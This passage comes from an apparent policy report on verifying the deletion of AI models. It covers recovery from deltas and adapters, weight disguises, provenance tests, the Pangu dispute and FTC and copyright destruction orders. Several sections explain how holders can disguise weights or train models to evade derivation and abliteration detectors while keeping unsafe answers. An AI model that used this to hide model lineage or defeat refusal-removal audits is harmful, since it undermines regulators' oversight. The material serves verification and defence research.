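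Deleting Vicuna's delta would have achieved little in any case. Fine-tuning took eight chips one day, or 192 chip-hours, which is 0.14% of what LLaMA took, so R was about 0.0014 for anyone who had LLaMA and similar conversations. The delta matters much more when post-training takes a lot of compute. Suppose the base model in the example is public and its developer has spent another 1.2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, which would occupy the 10,000 chips for 35 days. R is then about 0.1 for the public, but near zero for anyone who obtains the delta. If Thinking Machines' prediction about R1-Zero holds at this scale, the result of those 35 days of computation could fit in a half-gigabyte file.

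### When different parties hold the base and the delta

Two companies can each hold part of a variant under an ordinary business arrangement. A developer keeps its base model private and runs it for customers, each of whom has an adapter trained on its own data. One server can hold the base and many adapters in memory and apply the right adapter for each user. If the developer promises to delete a customer's variant, it destroys the adapter and keeps the base. If the customer has saved a copy of the adapter, uploading it would restore the variant within minutes.

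This split is uneven, unlike the random one described earlier, in which each piece was noise. The adapter alone has an R of about 1 because it contains no base. The base alone is a working model, and its R equals the cost of repeating the fine-tuning. An inspector who checks the two companies separately could reasonably clear the first and worry only slightly about the second.

Under a non-transfer pledge, the order of events can matter. Suppose a developer gives a partner its base model in January, promises in March not to transfer the improved version, and in April sends an update that turns the base model into the improved version. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, show how small such an update can be. During reinforcement learning, some machines train the model while others run it to generate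 attempts and constantly need the latest weights. They found that about 99% of the 16-bit weights stay the same from one step to the next, because most changes are so small that rounding removes them. Their system sends only the new values and their positions. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 140 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, and the receiving machine ends up with exactly the same weights as the sender. They ran the system over the public internet. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a similar system and also reports that about 99% of the weights stay the same.

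At the same ratio, a one-step update to the example would be 20 gigabytes and take 16 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. An update covering all of post-training would be larger, because different weights change at different steps. The 350 gigabytes in the table would take just under five minutes to send. A pledge that forbids sending "a copy of the model" may not clearly forbid either transfer, even though the partner ends up with a complete copy.

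Two parties can also recover the base by combining files they hold separately. For example, if the developer destroys a covered base but keeps an old adapter, and a customer lawfully holds the model merged with that adapter, they can subtract the adapter from the merged model.

### Merged, enlarged and repurposed models

A company's list of fine-tuned variants may leave out models that it made in less familiar ways. Developers can merge two variants of one base, for instance a model good at code and another good at French, by averaging their weights:

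M = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂

If W₁ is the covered model and the holder still has W₂, simple algebra recovers the covered model from the merged one:

W₁ = (M − (1 − λ)W₂) / λ

In the example, this takes about 3 × 10^12 operations, so R is about 3 × 10^−14. Dividing by λ magnifies the rounding errors in M. It doubles them if the models are mixed equally and multiplies them by 20 if the covered model makes up only 5% of the mixture. A merged model with a small share of the covered model is therefore a poor source of the covered model's exact weights, though the owner of the other parent model may need only approximate weights.

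Developers also enlarge models by repeating some layers to make a deeper network, or by copying one block of a dense model several times to provide the initial experts for a mixture of experts. They then continue training so that the copies specialise. Before that training starts, the enlarged model contains all the original weights, and anyone who knows the layout can recover them by discarding the duplicates. Training changes each copy differently, much as full fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The enlarged model has a different number of parameters and perhaps a different name, so a search for models of the covered model's size or architecture would not find it.

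Some derivatives are easy to overlook because they don't produce text. Reinforcement learning from human preferences, for example, uses a reward model, which scores answers. Developers commonly make one by taking a language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and training it on people's judgements. They build safety filters and search tools in much the same way. An inventory of chatbots would omit these models, although each may contain nearly all of the model it started from.

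The holder of a scoring model needs a new output layer to turn it back into a model that writes. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, that layer has about a billion parameters, or 0.1% of the example model's total. The holder would have to train the layer and perhaps repair some of the changes made by the scoring work. This would probably take a small fraction of the compute used in the original training, though none of the studies described here measured it. Some models use the same table of numbers to read and write tokens, so their files still contain the missing layer.

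A reward model can also carry a variant's abilities over to a different base. An existing technique steers a newer model by applying the difference between the outputs of an old base and its fine-tuned variant to the newer model's outputs, without changing its weights. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) replaces the old pair with one reward model trained for the purpose, which works with any base that uses the same vocabulary. In tests on language and vision models, this method had comparable accuracy to the existing technique and took less computation to run. A developer who deleted a covered variant but kept such a reward model could give much of the variant's special ability to the next base, and the new combination would contain none of the variant's weights.

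### When further training makes a new model

Almost every developer would agree that a model with one adapter added is still the same model underneath, and a model trained from scratch on the old one's hardware is clearly new. Between these lies every degree of further training. One way to place a variant on this scale is to measure how far its weights have moved. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, uses the relative weight change:

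ρ = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

The bars stand for the size of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In a matrix with just four weights, 0.035, −0.012, 0.004 and −0.021, changing each weight by 0.002 gives a ρ of 0.09. That is about the average change in Li and colleagues' most heavily trained model.

A limit on ρ would be easy to write into a pledge, but ρ is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. Morris and colleagues changed a model's test scores considerably by adjusting only 13 numbers. A holder can also produce a large ρ without changing the model's behavior at all, by reordering the units inside a layer and reordering the next layer's weights to match. Counting changed weights is no better, because light supervised fine-tuning can change far more of them than months of reinforcement learning.

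Computation is a more natural measure, and some legal drafts count a variant as a new model once its additional training reaches a set percentage of the original computation. But additional training doesn't necessarily remove the covered model's abilities. If the developer in the example trains the covered model on another 20 trillion tokens, half of the variant's computation is new, but the variant can probably still do everything the covered model could, so R remains close to zero. R rises only if the later training makes the model forget, and even then brief retraining may restore the lost abilities.

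If two states want to eliminate a dangerous ability, a variant counts as a new model only when recovering the ability from it takes about as much work as getting it from the best public model. Keeping the variant then gives its holder no advantage. Because this test depends on what is public, a variant could later pass it just because someone else released a better model. A court that wants a company to give up the benefit of data it had no right to use may instead care whether the variant was built from a model trained on that data. The court would then have reason to cover the variant even if the later training was a hundred times larger than the original.

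## Testing whether a file derives from the covered model

A clause that covers derivatives will lead to disputes about particular files. The holder of a 2-terabyte file may say that it contains a different, independently trained model, and an inspector needs a way to check this claim.

The simplest check compares cryptographic hashes, which are short values computed from a file's bytes (32 bytes long for SHA-256, a common method, whatever the file's size). If the developer in the example lists the hashes of its weight files, inspectors can search other disks for the same hashes without seeing the weights. A match means the files are identical, since nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. But flipping a single bit gives a completely different hash, so a mismatch shows only that the files differ somewhere.

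### Changing the weights but not the behaviour

Fine-tuning and quantization change a model's hash, but usually also change its behaviour slightly. A holder can avoid even that. Take one neuron of a common type called ReLU, which multiplies its input x by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by an outgoing weight. With weights of 2 and 3, the output is

3 × max(0, 2x) = 6 × max(0, x)

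If someone changes the weights to 4 and 1.5, it is

1.5 × max(0, 4x) = 6 × max(0, x)

Either way, an input of 1 gives 6 and an input of −1 gives 0. Doubling and halving are exact in a computer's binary arithmetic, so there is no rounding difference.

Large language models mostly use other kinds of neuron, but many of these allow similar rescaling. Shuffling a layer's neurons and adjusting the next layer to match also preserves the outputs, and a layer of 8,192 neurons has about 10^28,503 possible orders.

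Rotation disguises a model more thoroughly. Between layers, a model carries a list of perhaps 8,192 numbers for each token. A holder can rotate the coordinates of this list, like turning the axes of a graph, and adjust every matrix that takes the list as input or adds to it. The outputs stay the same apart from rounding, but nearly every number in the file changes. For the example model, the rotation takes about 1.6 × 10^16 operations, so R is around 10^−10.

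Shuffling and rescaling weights is enough to evade tests that compare them directly, according to *FNF* (2026). Enlarged models are also harder to compare with their sources. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers and its source, Mistral 7B, has 32, so their layers don't line up one to one.

### Comparing weights

Tests of derivation look for signs of a common origin that survive such changes. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of the assumption that two models began training from independently chosen random weights. The test requires both models' weights and gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed if that assumption were true.

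The test relies on the arbitrary order of neurons within a layer. Training starts from random numbers, so there is no reason to expect neuron 5 in one model to resemble neuron 5 in an unrelated model. The program finds the best one-to-one pairing between the neurons in a layer of one model and those in the same layer of the other. If the models are related, most neurons pair with the neuron in the same position, whereas the pairing is random if they are unrelated. The program measures how closely the pairing follows the original order and combines the results from all layers.

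Zhu and colleagues applied this test to 21 public models with the architecture of Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs with negligible p-values. One of the models was Llemma, which had been trained on 750 billion more tokens after Llama 2. The test also linked miqu, the leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2 70B, as Mistral's chief executive had said.

This null hypothesis doesn't quite match the legal question. A model trained only on the covered model's outputs counts as independent, however well it imitates them, but two models that started from the same random weights count as related even if nobody copied anything. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, trained four small models from two random seeds and two datasets, and the models that shared a seed were clearly similar despite different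 data. Two laboratories that used the same code and a default seed could therefore produce matching models by accident.

A holder can defeat the basic test by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning. Zhang and Goldstein deal with this by comparing embedding tables, which contain a list of n numbers for each token. Their program finds the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's, then the reordering closest to that rotation. A score c measures how well the two agree, up to a maximum of n, and the p-value is at most roughly

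p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! corrects for the program picking the best of n! possible reorderings. In one experiment, researchers gave a small Qwen model with n = 896 a different set of tokens and a blank embedding table, then continued training it. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5, too low to be evidence of a connection because the formula gives a p below 1 only when c exceeds about 102. After 3.3 billion tokens, c was 179.6 and p was 10^−4,750. Comparing only the embedding tables would therefore have missed the connection early in the retraining.

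This method made no errors on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for such tests, while four earlier methods were between 81.2% and 99.6% accurate. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that it might still miss some combinations of disguises.

### Comparing activations

Activations are the numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text. An examiner gives the covered model and the disputed model the same prompts, records their activations and computes how similar they are. This requires running the disputed model and reading its internal state. Most of these tests have no formal null hypothesis and treat a score above some threshold as evidence of a relationship.

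*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six tests on 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and quantized versions. It counted two models as related if their score was at least 0.5.

| Test | What it compares | Related pairs missed | Unrelated pairs wrongly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights directly | 8.3% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that shuffling doesn't change | 6.1% | 0% |
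| REEF | Activations in one layer | 0% | 100% |
| CREF | Activations for chosen concepts | 0% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Attention patterns for paired prompts | 0% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | How much each layer changes the activations | 0% | 0% |

Three of the activation tests wrongly linked most of the unrelated models, partly because models trained on similar text represent it in similar ways. The usual similarity score also has a statistical bias. With 200 prompts and 8,192 numbers per prompt, it was 0.976 for two sets of random numbers, and a correction reduced it to 0.001. Even with the correction, seven unrelated models had an average similarity of 0.69. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46.

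The same test can also give conflicting results. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, ran REEF on six pairs of unrelated models and got scores between 0.13 and 0.18, whereas the unrelated pairs tested by Tang and colleagues averaged 0.73. A court would need to know exactly how an expert ran the test and what scores the same set-up gave for models known to be unrelated.

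The weight tests had trouble with heavily altered models. Llemma's similarity to Llama 2 was 0.51 on PCS, barely above the threshold, and 0.02 on ICS. PCS fell to between 0.02 and 0.03 for versions of Llama 2 with most of their weights pruned. TrFP, which Tang and colleagues developed, averaged 0.91 after pruning, 0.88 after quantization and 0.81 after merging. Its perfect record is encouraging, but all the pairs came from seven families, so there were far fewer independent trials than pairs.

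Tang and colleagues also trained models specifically to evade TrFP. The similarity score fell towards −1, the lowest possible, when the attacker knew the test prompts, but stayed above 0.5 on prompts the attacker didn't know. An inspectorate using this test would therefore have to keep its prompts secret from the holder.

Zhu and colleagues used activations differently, to make their test resistant to shuffling. Each neuron in many current models combines two intermediate results, and any shuffle must move both together. The program matches the two models' neurons once using the first set of results and again using the second. If the models are related, the two matchings agree, whatever order the neurons are in. Across 141 pairs of unrelated models, the output was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as a p-value should be, and for related pairs it was close to zero. It stayed close to zero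 when the researchers replaced individual blocks of a model and trained the replacements from scratch. The test also identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had kept when it pruned that model to make Llama 3.2 3B. The drawback is that the output behaves like a p-value without a mathematical guarantee that it is one.

### Comparing outputs

If the disputed model runs behind a commercial service, an examiner may be able to see only its answers, and simple comparisons of answers are unreliable. Zhu and colleagues found that the first LLaMA's outputs were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were, although Meta built CodeLlama from Llama 2 and trained the first LLaMA separately. Zhang and colleagues report an output similarity of 0.03 between Llama 2 and a Chinese model derived from it, but 0.99 between Llama 2 and the first LLaMA.

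Unusual knowledge can be better evidence. Zhang and Goldstein mention a 2024 case in which investigators linked the model Llama3-V to another, MiniCPM, by asking about rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones. But a model could also have learned such things from the other model's outputs or from the same data.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a more rigorous test, whose null hypothesis is that the disputed model was trained independently of the owner's. The test checks whether the disputed model's behaviour correlates with the order of the training text used for the owner's model. If that order was random, an independently trained model's behaviour would correlate with it only by chance, so the test can give exact p-values. The owner needs a record of the order, so a developer that destroyed its training logs along with the weights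 could no longer run the test. The owner also needs either a large amount of output from the disputed model or the means to retrain several models for comparison.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture of experts with 72 billion parameters. Within days, a group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller dense model from Alibaba. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), alleges that Huawei turned the Qwen model into a mixture of experts and trained it further, but claimed to have trained Pangu from scratch.

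For each layer, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights (how widely they are spread) in each of four attention matrices. This gives four curves that show how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves to a common average and range of variation, then measured how closely the two models' curves matched. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, though some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. As a check, they also compared an earlier Qwen mixture of experts with the dense model that Alibaba had acknowledged building it from, and found strong similarities.

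*Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a company can reuse code and still train its own weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports. The lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips, rather than further training anyone else's model, and had properly licensed and marked its open-source code. By then the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, where HonestAGI had posted it, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy remained available.

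According to zhangxinyue, critics on Chinese forums objected that standard deviations can't establish copying. The objection has merit because two matrices can have the same standard deviation without sharing any weights, and similar training settings might produce similar curves. Still, the method did well in later tests, with 99.6% accuracy on LeaFBench.

Zhang and colleagues re-examined Pangu using a different summary of the weights, based on the relative strengths of the directions in each matrix. They found a similarity of 0.91 to Qwen2.5-14B but only 0.30 to the older Qwen1.5-14B, and describe Pangu as derived from the Qwen2.5-14B family. But their method also gave 0.92 for the first LLaMA and Llama 2, a pair they list as unrelated, so the Pangu score alone isn't enough to establish whether Pangu derives from Qwen. Zhang and Goldstein class Pangu among models "of unclear origin".

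Together, the two comparisons make a connection with Qwen more likely than not, but a court should want stronger evidence. Both comparisons reduce millions of weights to a few numbers per layer. A close match between individual neurons or coordinates would be much harder to explain by similar training. Both models' weights are public, so any expert can check for such a match.

### A test on unfamiliar models

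Even a test that does well on familiar models may do worse on new ones. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) looked for models that users had modified to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Hurtado assembled a registry of 273 checkpoints but had enough computing power to evaluate only 94, of which 57 had their refusals removed and 37 had harmless changes. The auditor already knows the base model in this setting, so the test checks how someone changed the model rather than where it came from.

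One of the two signals uses the model's weights. The auditor subtracts the disputed model's weights from the base model's and measures what share of the difference lies along a single direction. Removing refusals tends to concentrate the difference in this way. To see how the test would do on unfamiliar models, Hurtado set the threshold using some model families and applied it to a family left out. The weight signal caught 72% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. With so few models, the true detection rate could be from about 60% to 82%. Adding a signal based on activations raised detection to 90% with the same false alarm rate.

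The weight signal also responds to other concentrated edits, including ones that make a model refuse more. A determined owner can evade both signals. Hurtado trained a small Qwen model to pass the combined test while still giving unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

The simplest way to cheat was to name an already altered copy as the submitted model's base. This required no training and nearly eliminated the difference between the two. Only two models were tried this way, and both passed. Hurtado therefore recommends identifying the base by a hash that its publisher has signed. Although a hash can't recognise a derivative, it can confirm that the examiner is comparing the disputed file with the right model.

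### What a court or an inspectorate could rely on

A matching hash should settle a dispute. If the hashes differ, the best evidence is a test that matches individual neurons or coordinates, run by an expert who has both sets of weights. If the test's assumptions hold, a p-value as small as 10^−4,750 rules out coincidence for practical purposes. It doesn't show which model came first or whether both came from a third, but dated checkpoints and training logs can help to establish that.

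A negative result deserves less weight, especially under a treaty between rival states, where the holder expects the test and has time to prepare. None of these tests can distinguish an encrypted copy, or one half of a random split, from noise. An adapter doesn't contain the base model's weights, so comparing the two probably wouldn't show a connection. An inspector could instead add the adapter to the covered model and see whether the combination works better than the model alone.

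Every test also needs something to compare the disputed file with. If a developer destroys every copy and record of the covered model, nobody can later show that a file found elsewhere derives from it. Someone therefore has to prepare a reference before the deletion.

The reference can be smaller than the model itself. A list of hashes is tiny but finds only exact copies. A TrFP fingerprint of Kimi K2, a model as large as the example, takes up less than 150 kilobytes, but it commits the inspectors to one method and one set of prompts. The embedding table would be more flexible, and with the vocabulary assumed earlier, the example's would take up 2.1 gigabytes. Anyone who had only the table would still have to repeat nearly all of the training, so R would be about 1.

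A developer could hand over a table from some other model, so inspectors would have to take the table from the covered model themselves or check the table's source against a trusted hash. If nobody kept a reference, an acknowledged variant of the covered model could partly serve as one, because tests for a common origin also link two variants of the same base.

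## How court orders and settlements have described what must be destroyed

US orders to destroy models have mostly been based on training data, and cover any model that a company built with data it had no right to use. Such an order may cover two files that have no weights in common, so an examiner needs records of what went into each model, in addition to any test of derivation that compares a disputed file with a known model.

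### Orders based on unlawfully obtained data

Many of these orders come from cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, an older remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the FTC's first use of it to its 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data through an app.

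The FTC's *Final Order* in that case required the company to destroy the data, along with all "information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" derived even partly from it. The company had ten days from the order's effective date to destroy this material and 30 days to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to give the FTC a sworn list of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it. The order required those recipients to delete the material only if they were acting in concert with the company and knew of the order.

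Everalbum ran a photo app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2021) gave the company 90 days to destroy all "Affected Work Product", defined as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users, and to send the FTC a sworn statement confirming that it had done so. A separate clause let Everalbum keep face embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from a picture of a face, for users who consented by the deadline. The clause on models has no such exception, so Everalbum had to destroy a model even if everyone whose pictures had trained it later agreed to their use.

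The definition then reappeared with small changes that affect what it covers. In 2022 WW (formerly Weight Watchers) settled a case about Kurbo, its weight-management app for children. The order, as quoted in the law firm Wiley Rein's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), covers models developed using personal information "Collected from Children through the Kurbo Program", again with a 90-day deadline and a sworn statement. The FTC (2022) announced this as a duty to destroy work product that used illegally collected data, but the definition is broader because it applies whether or not the collection was illegal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) explains that WW could keep the data from accounts whose parents received notice and consented. Read literally, the order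 still required WW to destroy any model trained on that data.

A year later, the definition for the school platform Edmodo closed this gap. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023) limits affected work product to models developed using children's information that Edmodo collected without a parent's consent or a school's authorisation.

Ring, which makes home security cameras, got much easier terms. Its employees and contractors had watched and labelled customers' videos for research. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) covers only models that Ring had identified, or could reasonably identify, as developed from "review and annotation" of videos from before March 2018. A company with poor records can reasonably identify fewer models, so under this wording it would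 have to destroy fewer. The definition also excludes models trained on videos that nobody had labelled.

Ring could also keep a covered model if deletion was "technically infeasible". Its chief executive then had to give a sworn statement that named the model and explained the difficulty. The order doesn't define "technically infeasible", which might cover a backup that nobody can alter before it expires.

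Rite Aid's order, also from 2023, goes further than the others on third parties. The pharmacy chain had used face recognition to look for shoplifters. The FTC required it to delete customers' images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Law360 reports that Rite Aid had to notify every third party involved, including vendors that had received the images. Because the order was against Rite Aid, a vendor that ignored the instruction would not necessarily have violated it.

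The FTC has since moved away from requiring deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that people regard deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures". On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required no deletion, and neither did a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney.

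Clarifai deleted the material although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) puts the number of photos at about three million. According to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. Nine days later it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on it. That statement is weaker assurance than a sworn statement to a regulator under an order would be.

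The largest recent case followed the same trend. In August 2026, TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle claims over children's privacy, with $100 million of that due once a court cancels an earlier decree against its predecessor, Musical.ly. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026) describes the payments and the changes TikTok had already made, but does not mention deleting data or models.

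### Which files the FTC's wording would reach

The FTC's definitions refer to models and algorithms but not to backups, checkpoints or the other files that training leaves behind. Whether a definition covers a particular file depends on whether the file is a model or an algorithm and whether the company used the data to develop it. Cambridge Analytica's order covers "any information", so whether a file counts as a model or an algorithm mostly doesn't matter there. The table compares the two wordings and gives what seem the most natural readings, which a court might not follow.

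| File | "Models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the data | "Any information or work product" originating from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Backup or serving copy of the finished weights | Covered | Covered |
| Checkpoint from before training reached the data | Not covered | Not covered |
| Checkpoint from after that point | Covered | Covered |
| Quantized or pruned version | Almost certainly covered | Covered |
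| 32-bit master copy in the optimizer state | Probably covered | Covered |
| The optimizer's two moments alone | Doubtful | Covered if the data affected them |
| Adapter trained on the data, for a clean base | Probably covered | Covered |
| Adapter trained on other data, for a covered base | Arguable | Probably covered |
| Delta between a covered variant and its base | Arguable | Covered |
| Log of the order in which training used the data | Probably not covered | Arguable |

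The FTC's usual wording covers checkpoints well. It includes those from side branches and discarded experiments as well as the official run, and it exempts checkpoints that weren't trained on improperly obtained data if the company can show which ones they are.

The words "in part" also apply to a quantized copy, because engineers could not have made it without a model that had learned from the data. A holder might argue that the engineers worked from the weights and never touched the original data, but "in part" makes it hard to exclude such indirect use. A full fine-tuned variant of a covered base model should be covered for the same reason.

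The optimizer state is harder to classify. A court would probably call the 32-bit master copy of the weights a model, wherever the engineers stored it. The two moments are neither a model nor an algorithm in ordinary speech, but leaving them out does little harm because they are almost useless on their own.

Adapters and deltas are the more serious gap. Suppose a company must destroy a base model but has also trained an adapter for it on lawful data. The base affected every step of the adapter's training, so the unlawful data used to train the base had some influence on the adapter. The company could argue that an adapter isn't a model, because it does nothing alone, and that the data used to develop it was lawful. If the company wins, it can keep a file that would let anyone with a merged copy recover the base.

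"Algorithm" has the opposite problem. It can be read too broadly, because engineers use the word for both a trained model and the method that trains it. If a company chose its learning rate or architecture after trials on unlawful data, it arguably developed them partly using that data. An order read that way could forbid the company from reusing its own training code, even though the code contains nothing from anyone's photos.

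These definitions depend on where a model came from, not on what the holder could do with the file. The company may therefore train an equally capable model on lawful data the next day. An order of this kind would do little to help two states eliminate a dangerous ability.

### When destroying a model is proportionate

The phrase "in part" in the FTC's usual wording sets no minimum share of unlawful data. If a single 1,000-token document among the example's 20 trillion tokens was unlawful, the wording would cover the whole model, even though that document made up only one part in 20 billion of the training data. Training a replacement for 350 days on 10,000 chips would cost $168 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

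In *The Deletion Remedy*, Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) accepts that deleting models can deter wrongdoing and stop continuing harm. His main objection is that the remedy, in its current form, does not depend on whether, or how much, the unlawful data contributed to the model. The threat of losing a model could also discourage useful technology.

His solution comes from equity, the body of US law that governs injunctions and similar remedies. It gives judges discretion to consider how culpable the defendant was, how the hardship of an order compares with its benefit, and whether a narrower remedy would do. Under this approach, a company that knowingly scraped private medical records would be more likely to lose its model than one that innocently bought a dataset with a few bad entries.

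Narrower remedies depend heavily on which files survive. If the single document appeared halfway through the example run and the developer kept a checkpoint from just before it, the developer could destroy everything saved after that checkpoint and resume from there, repeating only half the training. Without that checkpoint, the judge must order the whole model destroyed, leave it in place, or rely on methods that try to remove the document's influence from the finished weights.

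The objection is weaker against the orders the FTC obtained. Everalbum used its customers' faces to build face recognition, so the data was central to the product. With a large language model, the disputed data can be one document in a vast collection, and if a regulator copied the 2021 definition into an order about such a model, a judge might refuse to approve it.

In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Christina Lee questions whether deletion fits the harm. She distinguishes orders that respond to how a company made a model, which resemble taking away a wrongdoer's profits, from orders that respond to how someone used it, which resemble a product recall. Much of Rite Aid's order is of the second kind, because the FTC's complaint was largely about a system that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves.

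Lee argues that both kinds often miss the people responsible, because many companies contribute to one AI system. Destroying a base model may ruin customers who built products on it and did nothing wrong. If a retailer deletes its copy of a faulty system, the vendor may keep selling the system to others. She says courts should check that a remedy matches the harm and consider its effects on the whole supply chain before ordering it.

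Her argument bears on how broad a definition should be. A clause that covers every derivative closes loopholes, but it also affects more innocent holders with each generation of derivatives. A court can partly address this by giving them time to switch to another model. A treaty about dangerous abilities would find it harder to allow that time, because an innocent holder's copy is as dangerous as anyone else's.

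### Whether the weights are themselves a copy

Under section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act, a court may also order, as part of its final judgment, the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of copies that infringe copyright. The order can cover the plates, moulds, masters and "other articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced". Congress had printing plates and master tapes in mind, but the wording could also describe a model that outputs a song's lyrics on request.

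The New York Times relied on this section in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft to ask the court to order the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporate its articles. A claimant can argue that the weights are a copy, because they contain the work in a form that a machine can reproduce, or that they are an article for making copies, even if they contain no copy of the work. A court that accepts either argument can still decline to order destruction, because the section provides only that it "may" do so.

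In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in November 2025, a British court rejected the argument that a model's weights were a copy. Getty, which licenses photographs, had dropped its claim about the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country by making the trained weights available there.

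Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" could be an intangible file, but she dismissed the claim because the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs and had never done so. Training had adjusted the weights in response to the photographs, but she did not think this made them an infringing copy. If she had, Getty could have asked for an order to hand them over. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal her ruling on the weights. Getty won only a limited finding of trade mark infringement, over older versions of the model that had generated images with its watermarks.

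A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result in a case brought by GEMA, which represents German songwriters. ChatGPT had returned the lyrics of nine well-known songs, largely word for word, in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the weights contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. It reached this conclusion even though the lyrics were spread over the parameters as probabilities, because a user could retrieve them.

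The court granted GEMA an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and found that it owed damages. The injunction covered reproducing the lyrics both in the models and in their answers. Blocking the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers with a filter would address only the second part, because the weights would still contain the lyrics. The court did not order OpenAI to destroy GPT-4, although German law gives copyright owners a right to have unlawful copies destroyed where that is proportionate.

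The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence. The evidence before the London judge indicated that the model did not store the photographs, while the Munich judges had printouts proving that the model in their case could reproduce the song lyrics. A British court might rule differently on a model that had memorised a photograph, and the Munich reasoning doesn't imply that every model contains a copy of everything it was trained on.

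If courts follow the Munich approach, copyright will cover a different set of files from the FTC's definitions, because a file will count as a copy only if someone can still extract the work from it. A checkpoint that was trained on a song once but couldn't reproduce it would not count as a copy, though the FTC's wording would cover it. Heavy quantization or pruning might remove a model's ability to reproduce exact lyrics while preserving most of its other abilities, and the owner could then argue that the smaller version isn't a copy. Each file would therefore need its own test. Fine-tuning a chatbot to refuse requests for lyrics would not show that its weights contain no copy, because others can undo such training.

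The largest copyright settlement over AI training did not require the developer to destroy its models. In June 2025, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training on books was fair use, which is lawful without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion and, after final judgment, to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries and the copies made from them, except any it was legally required to keep.

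That promise doesn't cover any model, so it leaves R near zero. This fits the judge's ruling, which found fault with the library but not the training. The settlement would be a poor template for a pledge about the model.

### How precisely an injunction must describe its target

A broad definition can fail in court if its scope is unclear. Rule 65(d) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe "in reasonable detail" what it forbids or requires, without referring to the complaint or another document. The Supreme Court explained in *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974) that the rule prevents confusion and protects people from punishment under an order too vague to understand.

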